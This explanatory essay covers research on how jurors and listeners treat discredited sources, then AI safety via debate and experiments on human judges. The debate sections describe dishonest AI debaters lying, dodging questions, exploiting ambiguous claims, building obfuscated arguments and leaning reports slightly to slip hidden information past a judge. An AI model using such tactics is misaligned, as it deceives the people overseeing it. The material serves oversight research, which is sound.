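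Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) had more than 600 students and other adults read scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist damaged the claims' credibility about as much as attacks on the evidence. Readers had good reason to care about the scientist's honesty, since they saw only a short statement of each claim and no data. However, an alleged conflict of interest did as much damage as alleged fraud. Treating the two alike is harder to justify, because many people with a reason to lie still tell the truth, whereas someone who committed fraud has already lied.

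### Mock jurors and criminal records

In court, the judge tells jurors how they may use evidence of dishonesty. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) describes two kinds of instruction. An instruction to disregard tells jurors to ignore something they have heard. A limiting instruction tells them not to draw a particular inference from a piece of evidence but lets them use it in other ways. When a defendant testifies and the jury learns of his past conviction, the judge normally gives a limiting instruction. Jurors may use the conviction to decide whether to believe him, but not to conclude that he is the sort of person who commits crimes.

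Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested whether people follow this instruction. They approached 160 adults in laundromats, supermarkets, airports and other places around Boston and gave each a two-page summary of a trial for car theft or murder. Some summaries didn't mention a criminal record. The others said the defendant had previously been convicted of the same crime, the other crime, or perjury, and included the judge's limiting instruction.

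If jurors used the record only to judge his testimony, the perjury conviction should have done the most harm. The results, with 40 people in each row, were different:

| Past conviction | Voted to convict | Defendant's credibility, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 42.5% | 3.70 |
| Same crime | 75% | 3.15 |
| The other crime | 52.5% | 3.70 |
| Perjury | 60% | 2.95 |

The differences in credibility were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in verdicts were not. The defendant's record still affected verdicts after the researchers allowed for how credible each person found him. Of the people who read about a record, 56 per cent said it made him more likely to be guilty, although the judge had told them not to use it that way.

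The defendant's low credibility ratings fit Friedman's argument that a past lie adds little when anyone in the defendant's position would lie. Even when nobody mentioned a record, the defendant averaged less than 4 out of 10, while the other witnesses averaged more than 7.

The experiment was limited because participants read a summary alone and never discussed it with other jurors. Everyone who read about a record also read the instruction, so the results can't show whether the instruction helped a little. In 1972, Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum had compared people who did and didn't get the instruction and found them equally likely to convict.

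Valerie Hans and Doob later taped the discussions of four-person mock juries. Groups that knew of the defendant's record sometimes treated it as evidence of guilt, and they spent no more time discussing his credibility than groups that didn't know of it.

Other mock-jury results vary widely. *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (Laudan and Allen, 2011) lists one experiment in which a criminal record raised the conviction rate from 17 to 40 per cent, another in which it made no difference once the jurors had deliberated, and some in which it mattered only for minor crimes. In a murder case used by Wissler and Saks, 10 of 20 people convicted when they read of no record, but only 7 of 20 did when the defendant had a conviction for car theft. The researchers suggest that jurors may resent a prosecutor who brings up something so minor, but with groups this small the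 difference could easily be due to chance.

### What happens in real trials

Eisenberg and Hans (2009) used questionnaires that judges and jurors had filled in after felony trials in the Bronx, Washington, Los Angeles and Phoenix. When a defendant had a criminal record, the jury learned of it in about half the cases where he testified, but in only about 9 per cent of those where he did not.

Researchers found that knowing about a defendant's criminal record made jurors more likely to convict in close cases, but the jurors who knew didn't rate the evidence as any stronger, as Dorf on Law's *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) explains. The researchers concluded that a record lowers the jury's threshold for conviction, according to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*. A juror may feel that a mistaken conviction would matter less if the defendant has committed crimes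 before. Such a juror accepts weaker proof without inferring anything from the record about the defendant's honesty or guilt.

Laudan and Allen draw a different lesson from the same trials. Juries convicted 77.8 per cent of defendants with records who testified when the jury knew of the record, and 76.6 per cent when it didn't. The figures were 72.7 and 71.4 per cent for those who didn't testify. Still, about 76 per cent of defendants with records were convicted, compared with about 56 per cent of those without.

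One possible explanation is that jurors guess which defendants have records. A defendant with no record can say so, testify and call character witnesses, so jurors may suspect that one who does none of these things is hiding something. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors have stronger evidence against people with records.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. If a record changes verdicts only in close cases, its effect may be barely visible in an average over all cases. Judges also decide which records to admit, and if they tend to exclude the most inflammatory ones, juries will mostly hear about milder ones. The figures therefore don't show that a particular record would make no difference to a particular jury.

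In the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that in evenly balanced cases the chance of acquittal fell from 65 per cent to 38 per cent when the jury knew the defendant had a criminal record (reported in Hornstein, *Between Rock and a Hard Place*, 1997). But Laudan and Allen point out that in this part of their study Kalven and Zeisel counted defendants as having a record only if they had also stayed silent at trial, so some of the fall may be due to their silence.

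### When a changed verdict is a mistake

Laudan and Allen explain that a criminal record doesn't necessarily mislead jurors when it changes their verdict. Researchers usually design mock trials to be close, so almost any further evidence of guilt could change the result.

Suppose a juror is 88 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty and will convict only at 90 per cent. The juror then learns of a past conviction and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which may be reasonable. The probability of guilt rises to about 92 per cent. Another juror with the same starting point and threshold overreacts, uses a ratio of 10, and ends up about 99 per cent sure. Both change their votes from "not guilty" to "guilty", so a researcher who records only verdicts can't tell which juror overreacted.

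Asking jurors for probabilities would help, but the researcher would still need to know the right ratio, which depends partly on how the police found the defendant. Suppose 60 per cent of guilty burglary suspects have an earlier burglary conviction. If the police find suspects through fingerprints left at the scene, perhaps 20 per cent of the innocent ones have such a conviction too, and the ratio is 3. But if the police find suspects by showing the victim photographs of convicted burglars, every suspect has a conviction, innocent or guilty, and the ratio is 1. The police have already used the conviction to select the suspect, so a juror who doesn't know how he was found may count it twice.

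Jurors can also break the legal rule without reasoning badly, because the rule exists partly for fairness. The Boston results are good evidence that people ignored the instruction, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated the chance of guilt.

### Innocent defendants who stayed silent

A defendant who fears how jurors will use his criminal record can refuse to testify, but jurors also penalize silence. For *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) ran a simulation with 400 mock jurors and reviewed earlier experiments and data from real trials. He concludes that silence hurts a defendant's chances about as much as testifying and having a conviction revealed.

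Ronald Cotton truthfully told a North Carolina jury that he had not committed the break-in and rape he was charged with. The jurors then heard that he had earlier convictions for breaking and entering and for assault with intent to rape, and they found him guilty. DNA evidence later cleared him. Nobody can know whether the jury would have believed him without hearing about his record.

Blume (2008), in *The Dilemma of the Criminal Defendant with a Prior Record*, studied people who had been convicted and later cleared by DNA evidence. He could determine whether 119 of them had testified, and found that 46 of the 119 had not. He could establish the criminal records of 35 of those 46, and 32 of the 35 (91 per cent) had prior convictions that prosecutors could have used against them.

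In his summary of the article, Blume reverses this figure and says that 91 per cent of innocent defendants with records stayed silent. But by his own count, 24 innocent defendants with usable convictions testified and 32 stayed silent. That makes 57 per cent silent, close to the 55 per cent he gives for defendants with records in general. Roberts later took the 91 per cent from Blume and repeated it in a law review article, so its appearance there is not independent support.

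The rest of Blume's evidence still suggests that these rules keep some innocent people from testifying. In almost all the cases where a defendant with a record had stayed silent, his lawyer said the main reason was to keep the jury from hearing about his record. In West Virginia and Montana, where prosecutors can seldom or never use convictions in this way, all seven people later cleared had testified despite their records. Seven is a small number, but the lawyers' explanations support the same conclusion.

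### Dismissing evidence along with the speaker

In *This Is Your Sword*, Stanchi and Bowen (2014) staged civil trials on video for mock jurors recruited from two real jury pools, in Philadelphia and in Snohomish County, Washington. Experienced trial lawyers checked the script. Some jurors learned that the plaintiff had a conviction for a crime of dishonesty.

In this experiment, evidence of dishonesty had no statistically significant direct effect on who won or on how credible jurors found the plaintiff, although lawyers generally expect such evidence to be devastating. The plaintiff's race, black or white, also made no significant difference. The results count against the evidence having a large effect in a case like this, but they don't rule out a small one.

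The conviction did change how jurors reached their decision. Those who heard about it decided first which party to believe and then who should win, as if believing one side meant disbelieving the other. Those who hadn't heard about it paid more attention to the merits of the case and could believe both parties.

This could lead jurors to neglect evidence that doesn't depend on either party's word. In a lawsuit over the collapsed beam, for example, jurors might spend their time comparing the owner's honesty with the worker's, even though the span and the weight on the floor would be more informative. Both parties might also be telling the truth, if the owner sincerely believed the contractor's figure of 9 millimetres.

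The clearest sign that listeners are dismissing evidence because of the speaker is that they rate the same argument lower when it comes from a worse source. In a classic experiment by Richard Petty and colleagues, described by Collins and colleagues, listeners were persuaded mainly by the source's reliability when the topic mattered little to them personally, and by the strength of the argument when it mattered more.

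Caring about the result only partly solves the problem. Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found that even when people thought a task important, a source's expertise affected how they interpreted an ambiguous message. An owner who has a lot to lose may therefore redo the contractor's arithmetic carefully, yet still interpret an unclear photograph of the beam to fit his opinion of the contractor.

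### Beliefs that outlast their source

People can also keep giving weight to what a source told them after learning that it was worthless. In experiments by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975), participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them how well they had done. The researchers then admitted that they had decided the scores in advance. Participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs.

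The groups differed only in their false scores, so the participants had no good reason to keep these beliefs. One explanation is that people quickly think of reasons why a score fits them, such as having always been a good judge of character, and still believe those reasons after learning that the score was false.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) found something similar when the false information wasn't about the participants themselves. People read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. This resembles what happened with the Iraqi fabricator's report, except that some of the analysts who used it may never have seen the warning.

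Doubts about a speaker can also fade while the message stays in memory, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) combined the results of many experiments and found that a message from a source with low credibility can become more persuasive over time, mainly when both the arguments and the reason for doubt first made a strong impression. The effect was larger when people learned about the source after the message.

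It can be reasonable to keep some belief in a claim after its source is discredited. If the owner learns that the contractor invented the 9-millimetre figure, but another engineer has since measured 8.5, the owner can still believe that the beam is sound. It is a mistake to remain as confident as before without being able to name any other evidence.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Limiting instructions are the usual remedy in court, but the evidence that they work is poor, and they may even backfire. Stanchi and Bowen describe an experiment by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox in which the defendant in a civil case had a perjury conviction. The conviction damaged his credibility only when the judge gave no limiting instruction. When the judge told jurors to use the conviction only to judge his credibility, they thought him more likely to have been negligent.

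Explaining the legal reason for an instruction doesn't reliably help either. In one set of experiments, a judge's explanation of why evidence was inadmissible backfired when the evidence was a past conviction, but not when it was hearsay. The researchers suspected that participants already had different views about whether it was fair to use each kind of evidence.

Keeping information from people while they judge something that doesn't depend on it works better than telling them to ignore it. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of hiding names at a computer science conference, where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities. The experiment concerned good reputations, and it can't show which reviewers were right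 about the papers, but it shows that hiding the names removed an influence that instructions might not have removed.

A listener who can't avoid learning who the speaker is can at least judge the checkable evidence first. This should help most when the evidence is ambiguous, since that is when knowing the source affects how people read it. A drawback is that doubts fade more when they arrive after the message, which is known as the sleeper effect. This is another reason to record the doubt next to the claim, as the owner can do in the maintenance file.

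When people keep believing something after its source is discredited, it helps to replace the false explanation as well as withdraw it. When Johnson and Seifert gave people evidence that arson had caused the fire, those people relied much less on the withdrawn explanation about paint and gas. Warning people about the error can also help. After Ross and colleagues explained how beliefs can survive the loss of their evidence, participants mostly gave up their mistaken views of their own ability.

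The owner could combine several of these remedies. A colleague could copy out the contractor's calculation without his name, so that the owner can check the formula and arithmetic before thinking about the roof report. If the contractor later admits that he made up the 9 millimetres, the owner should cross out that figure, recalculate how much the beam can hold from any other measurements, and keep people off the floor if there are none.

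## How a judge should treat a false statement in a debate between AI systems

People who supervise AI systems often can't check the systems' work, because it is too long or too difficult. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. When one debater is caught in a false statement, the judge must decide how far to believe its other statements, much as a juror must after watching a lawyer catch a witness lying. But the judge's verdict is also used to train the debaters, so it affects how they will argue next time.

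### The rules of the game

Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training adjusts the systems to win more often. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate each time.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something researchers have to test in each setting. They also use "lie" loosely. A judge can sometimes establish that a statement is false, but can seldom tell whether the system believed it, so the rules for judging debates apply to false statements in general.

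"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she should have lost, because giving up Alaska concedes that Bali was better.

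This would be a strange way to treat people, who often learn something from a discussion and change their minds. But the debate can only be short if each debater has to start with its best answer. Otherwise Alice could propose a new destination every time Bob refuted the last one. In a small experiment with images, Irving and colleagues found that a lying debater did much better when it didn't have to commit to a claim in advance.

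Bob also needs to refute only one of Alice's points, whereas a debater in a human contest should answer every point. If an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters can state how confident they are in each one. Bob can then attack a weak piece only if Alice overstated her confidence in it.

### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debate is about the sum of 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6. The right answer is 64, but Alice says 68. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to split the total into two halves. Bob picks the half that is wrong, and Alice has to split that too.

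| Alice's claim | What the judge adds | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers make 68 | Nothing yet | The total |
| The first four make 33 and the last four make 35 | 33 + 35 = 68 | The last four |
| 14 and 3 make 17, and 8 and 6 make 18 | 17 + 18 = 35 | The last pair |
| No further split is possible | 8 + 6 = 14, not 18 | |

The judge has caught a false statement with three additions instead of the seven needed to add up the whole list. With 1,024 numbers, the judge would need 10 additions instead of 1,023. Irving and colleagues describe a similar method for counting prime numbers, in which the debaters keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number.

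If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, however she splits it. But a wrong half doesn't prove that the total is wrong. Suppose Alice correctly says 64 but then splits it into 35 and 29, when the true halves are 33 and 31. Bob can lead the judge to a false sum, and Alice loses despite having the right answer. This rule doesn't hurt a debater that is honest and can add, since such a debater never has to give a false half.

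### Demski's question

In 2020 the AI researcher Abram Demski asked what instructions would lead a human judge to reward this kind of play. The 2018 proposal suggested telling judges that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing", but that leaves much unspecified. Demski wanted a rule that people could follow, that makes truthfulness the best strategy, and that gives useful feedback to debaters that aren't good yet.

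The obvious rule is for the judge to pick whichever answer now seems more likely to be right, as a juror would. Demski objected that a judge following this rule would not have to rule against a debater caught in a lie, because the lie may have little to do with which answer is right.

Suppose Alice argues that a beam will hold and Bob argues that it will fail. The judge is 90 per cent sure that Alice is right. Bob then proves that Alice gave a false date for the building. If debaters make such false statements in 20 of every 100 debates where their answer is right and in 40 of every 100 where it is wrong, the judge's confidence in Alice should fall to about 82 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The judge still rules for Alice, so the judge doesn't penalize Alice for the false statement and training doesn't discourage it.

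Early in training, when both debaters say many false things, catching one of them in a false statement is even weaker evidence about who is right. The debaters also have little reason to split up a sum, because the judge can't check a claim about half the list and has no reason to trust it. Late in training, the judge may trust Alice so much that Bob's accusations make no difference.

Demski therefore considered stricter rules. One resembles the rule in school debates, where any statement, including a refutation, stands unless the opponent refutes it. This gives an advantage to whoever speaks last. Alice could use the final turn to say that the first four numbers add up to 37, and Bob could not reply. Demski later suggested ending debates at random, so that neither side knows which statement will be the last.

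Under another rule, the first debater to make a provably false statement loses. If nobody proves anything false, the judge goes back to naming the more likely answer. Demski at first thought this rule would encourage honesty, then wrote a dialogue to show why it fails.

In the dialogue, the first debater says that a list of numbers adds up to 92, and gives no reasons. The second says the total is 91, and that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong. The second objects that debaters are supposed to support their claims with further claims that the other side can attack. The first debater, which goes on to win, replies that no rule requires this. It argues that there isn't time to add up the whole list, so the judge will have to decide based on trust, and that judges trust whoever answers first because that debater can choose the true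 answer.

Under this rule, every reason a debater gives is another chance to be caught in a false statement, so the debater with the better reputation does best by giving no reasons. A contractor with a good reputation would have the same incentive if clients punished errors in his calculations but accepted his assurances without any calculations.

### What to infer when nobody objects

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 proposal, replied that if a statement goes unchallenged while there is still time to dispute it, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time remaining. If the opponent does challenge it, the rest of the debate is about that statement, and the judge decides the winner on that alone. When no time is left, the judge has to make a best guess, and shouldn't accept a non-obvious reason just because a debater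 gave it.

This would change the result of Demski's dialogue. The judge can check that 50 and 41 make 91. If the first speaker challenges neither half, the judge accepts both and rules for 91. If the first speaker challenges the 50, the debaters have to keep splitting that half until they reach a pair the judge can add.

But debaters may leave a false statement alone because they don't expect to gain much by challenging it. Christiano acknowledged that his assumption won't hold early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to do significantly better by objecting. He considered it an open research question how much a judge can conclude from that silence. When there is time for only one reply, the fact that a claim went unrefuted is weak evidence that it is true.

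### A penalty is not an inference

Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI had tested debates with human debaters in the second half of 2019, before this exchange with Demski. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying or misleading lost. Judges also accepted any claim both debaters agreed on, for the same reason.

Barnes and Christiano knew the assumption might be false, since both debaters could be lying. They used it because, if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, the best strategy is to be honest. They were less sure how the rule would affect training, where a debater that lies a little may get no credit for lying less than before.

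As a way to estimate what is true, a rule that a debater loses for making a false statement is even harsher than the mandatory version of "false in one thing, false in everything". That maxim only told jurors to ignore the rest of a liar's testimony, while this rule gives victory to the opponent. The rule makes more sense as a penalty meant to change how debaters behave in future than as an inference about whether the present answer is right. Courts partly separate inference from punishment, because jurors weigh a witness's testimony and a different court can punish the witness for perjury.

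A judge of AI debates can also separate penalizing a false statement from estimating what is true. In the beam example, the judge could award the debate to Bob, to discourage false statements, and also record an 82 per cent chance that the beam will hold. Anyone deciding whether to load the floor should use the 82 per cent, not treat Bob's victory as proof that the beam will fail. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest punishing misleading statements even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

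If any slip loses the debate, debaters may also spend their time looking for trivial errors and say as little as possible themselves. One remedy is a smaller penalty. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed scoring each statement separately. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to refute the previous statement and loses 2 points when the opponent refutes one of its own statements. A debater loses no points for conceding.

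In Demski's example, a person asks two debaters what to do with $100. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues, so the second gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The first then gains 1 point, and the second loses 2 and concedes.

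In a zero-sum debate, a debater already caught lying might as well keep lying, since even a slim chance of winning is better than none. Under Demski's rule, each new lie carries its own penalty. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the debate ends after any statement, and that the opponent will refute a false reply if the debate continues. A false reply gains 1 point but has a 90 per cent chance of losing 2, for an average loss of 0.8. If the penalty were only 1 point, a false reply would gain 0.1 on average, and the debater would do better to lie than to concede. Even the 2-point penalty fails to deter lying if opponents refute fewer than half of all false replies.

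Demski later conceded that this was a weak argument for giving up zero-sum scoring. Rohin Shah had pointed out that researchers need to assume a dishonest debater can't always find another convincing reply. If it can, the judge has no way to tell an honest debate from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. Vojtech Kovarik had also warned that debaters may go easy on each other when one side's loss isn't the other's gain. Under Demski's rule, a debater that doesn't trust its opponent may concede at once to avoid losing more points.

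The rule does have one advantage. Suppose researchers could detect lying by looking inside a system. They couldn't simply punish lying in a zero-sum debate where Alice takes the best answer and Bob has to defend a worse one, because Bob's role requires it. In Demski's version, Bob could concede instead, so the researchers could punish lying by either debater.

### Copies of one model, and what their roles reveal

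A record of past lies helps a listener choose between two human speakers, but it may be useless to a judge choosing between two AI debaters, Alice and Bob. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. If Alice lied in yesterday's debate, the judge should then trust both of them less, because Bob is a copy of the same system, but the lie doesn't change which of them is more likely to be right today.

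A false statement in the present debate can still be informative, because the two copies defend different answers. In the beam example, a debater with the wrong answer was twice as likely to make a false statement as one with the right answer.

The debaters' roles can be more informative still. If Alice answers first and is well trained, Alice will usually take the best answer and leave Bob with a worse one. A judge who knows this may reasonably start 90 per cent sure that Alice is right, and Alice can then make false statements and still win. If the judge had started at 50 per cent, the false date would have lowered confidence in Alice to 33 per cent, and Bob would have won. So hiding which debater is likelier to be right can give a judge a reason to rule against a liar, even if the judge just names the likelier answer.

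Shah pointed out that researchers can make the game symmetrical, for instance by having both debaters answer at the same time and drawing new answers or a new question whenever the answers matched. Demski worried that copies of one model would give matching answers very often, even early in training, when they might agree on something false. He also considered letting Alice answer first but hiding the order from the judge. That might fail if Bob's answer seemed chosen to be close to Alice's, because Alice could point this out.

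Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, preferred yes-or-no questions with the sides assigned in advance. If a coin toss decides who argues for "yes", the judge learns nothing from the roles. The judge may still think one answer is more likely, but that is no reason to trust the debater assigned to argue for it.

### Cross-examination

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, people debated tricky physics problems, with one debater assigned to defend a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters often dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. When the rules forced them to discuss one claim at a time, they made the claim ambiguous and later chose whichever meaning suited them.

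Suppose a debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It claims that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the lower group, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the upper one. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the debater has counted the 5 twice.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. Researchers save a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim, and the opponent can ask this copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which group the opponent will challenge, so it can't tailor its answer to the challenge. If it says no, the upper group contains only one prime. If it says yes, the opponent can ask about the lower group, and either that group has only two primes or the groups overlap. If the debater later gives a different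 answer, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

A lawyer does something similar when confronting a witness with an earlier statement, but this works only if someone asked the right question at the time. An AI debater's opponent can go back and ask the question of a copy of the debater from that point in the debate. Researchers can't copy human debaters, so Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

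### When neither side can find the error

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", in which neither side knows where the error is. When Barnes argued both sides of one physics question, she was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

To build such an argument for a false conclusion, a debater picks a statement that, to both debaters, seems as likely to be true as false. It then claims that the statement is true and that, if it is true, the conclusion follows. Exactly one of these two claims must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checked ten of them at random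 would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

An honest debater may also need a long argument, and then every claim the judge checks will be true. To the judge, this looks almost the same as a dishonest debater's long argument. If the judge punishes only proven falsehoods, the dishonest debater can win, but rejecting every long argument would mean rejecting many good ones.

A standard test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Any such number has a factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater who insists that the number is prime can split the range up to the square root into two parts and claim that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano, who gave a similar example, didn't think it would fool a judge in practice,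 because the judge could see that factoring is much harder than running the test. They found their physics arguments more worrying because these looked so much like honest ones.

In the addition example, Bob always knew which half was wrong. In the original theory, debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the error, however long the argument. The later research is about what a judge can do without that assumption.

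### Writing everything out

One solution is to require debaters to show every step of their argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved that an honest debater can then win with little more effort than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the problem. For example, if an AI system drafted a long contract, a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

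The debater has to write out the reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it, given a great deal of time. The opponent can then point to any step that is wrong. This is a serious restriction, because experts know many things they can't spell out in steps a layperson could follow.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of such a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes out a computation with 1,048,576 steps, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. To decide whether he is right, the judge needs to read only 23 yes-or-no digits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its two inputs and its result. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and steps that are clearly right or wrong, so we can conclude little from it about vague claims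 or an error that Bob can't find.

### Putting the burden on the person making the argument

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead changed who has to find the error. Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

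Bob can defeat the obfuscated argument by giving each of Alice's first two claims a 50 per cent chance of being true. Neither of them knows which claim is false, so Alice can't reliably show that one of Bob's figures is wrong.

Some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 claims that all have to be true, and Bob gives each a 99 per cent chance. Alice could hardly object to any single estimate, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37 per cent. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds if these probabilities change slightly, which the researchers call a stable argument. If there isn't one, the judge rejects the claim even though it may be true. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly.

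The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its version, Bob can either challenge one of the smaller claims or win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on small errors.

Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 of the 99 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are not as she described. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim. Over ten such debates, he has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

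If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers supported the assumption, a single false one would have overturned the conclusion, and Bob's random pick might have had only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, Bob can win just by objecting to the narrow margin, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues argue that a judge should be suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

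The chance of catching a lie shrinks when the papers are too complicated to judge and the debaters have to split the claims again. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single debate would catch the lie only 1 time in 64, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better in general if it can use only people's judgements and no information about how they reach them.

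These rules let Alice lose even when nobody has proved anything false. That is reasonable as long as the judge treats the claim as unproven rather than false.

### A correct verdict from a one-sided debate

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate to influence the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many facts would prove this, but the debater chooses ones that suggest the owners neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. Its opponent may have no false statement to expose, and the judge may end up blaming the owners because the facts were presented selectively.

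Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this problem. At each step, a debater reports a probability, and the opponent can object only if the report is too far from the true probability. The debater can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little of the debater's message, but the information accumulates over many rounds.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent object to a run of reports that all lean the same way. By averaging the errors over 100 rounds, the opponent can detect a lean one-tenth as large as it could in a single round, but the judge then has to check more of the debate. This works against a steady lean, but they don't claim it stops every way of slipping in a message. They measured how much information the debate contained about the hidden subject, not whether human judges noticed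 it or changed their minds.

The judge in the bridge example can close the bridge based on the debate. Before blaming the owners, the judge should hold another debate about the cause, in which the opponent has a reason to bring up the facts left out of the first one.

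## What experiments show about judges of AI debates and AI judges of sources

Researchers hope that debate makes it harder for an AI system to mislead a judge, because an opponent can answer back. They usually test this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. When the judge could see all the material, debate helped less or not at all. Later experiments have added harder problems, newer AI systems and human judges with strong opinions.

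### Protecting people from a misleading adviser

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. In each session, a judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

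Debate raised the share of right answers from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0. Judges with mainstream views were right 71 per cent of the time after debate and 56 per cent after consultancy. Sceptics also did better after debate, but the difference could be due to chance.

The average for consultancy combines very good and very bad advice. The results for judges with mainstream views show how much depended on which answer the consultant defended:

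| Change of mind | Debate | Consultant with the right answer | Consultant with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started right, ended wrong | 13% | 9% | 61% |
| Started wrong, ended right | 43% | 78% | 9% |

Adding an opponent prevented most of the harm a misleading adviser could do, but it also made it harder to correct judges who were wrong. Overall, 86 per cent of these judges ended up right after hearing a single adviser argue for the right answer, 29 per cent after hearing one argue for the wrong answer, and 71 per cent after a debate. By these figures, a listener would do better with a single adviser only if that adviser was right more than about three times in four. An adviser's record can therefore help a listener decide whether to hear the other side, as well as what to believe. The three-in-four threshold is rough, because it comes from a few hundred sessions and judges might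 react differently to an adviser whose record they knew.

Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. Saying "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

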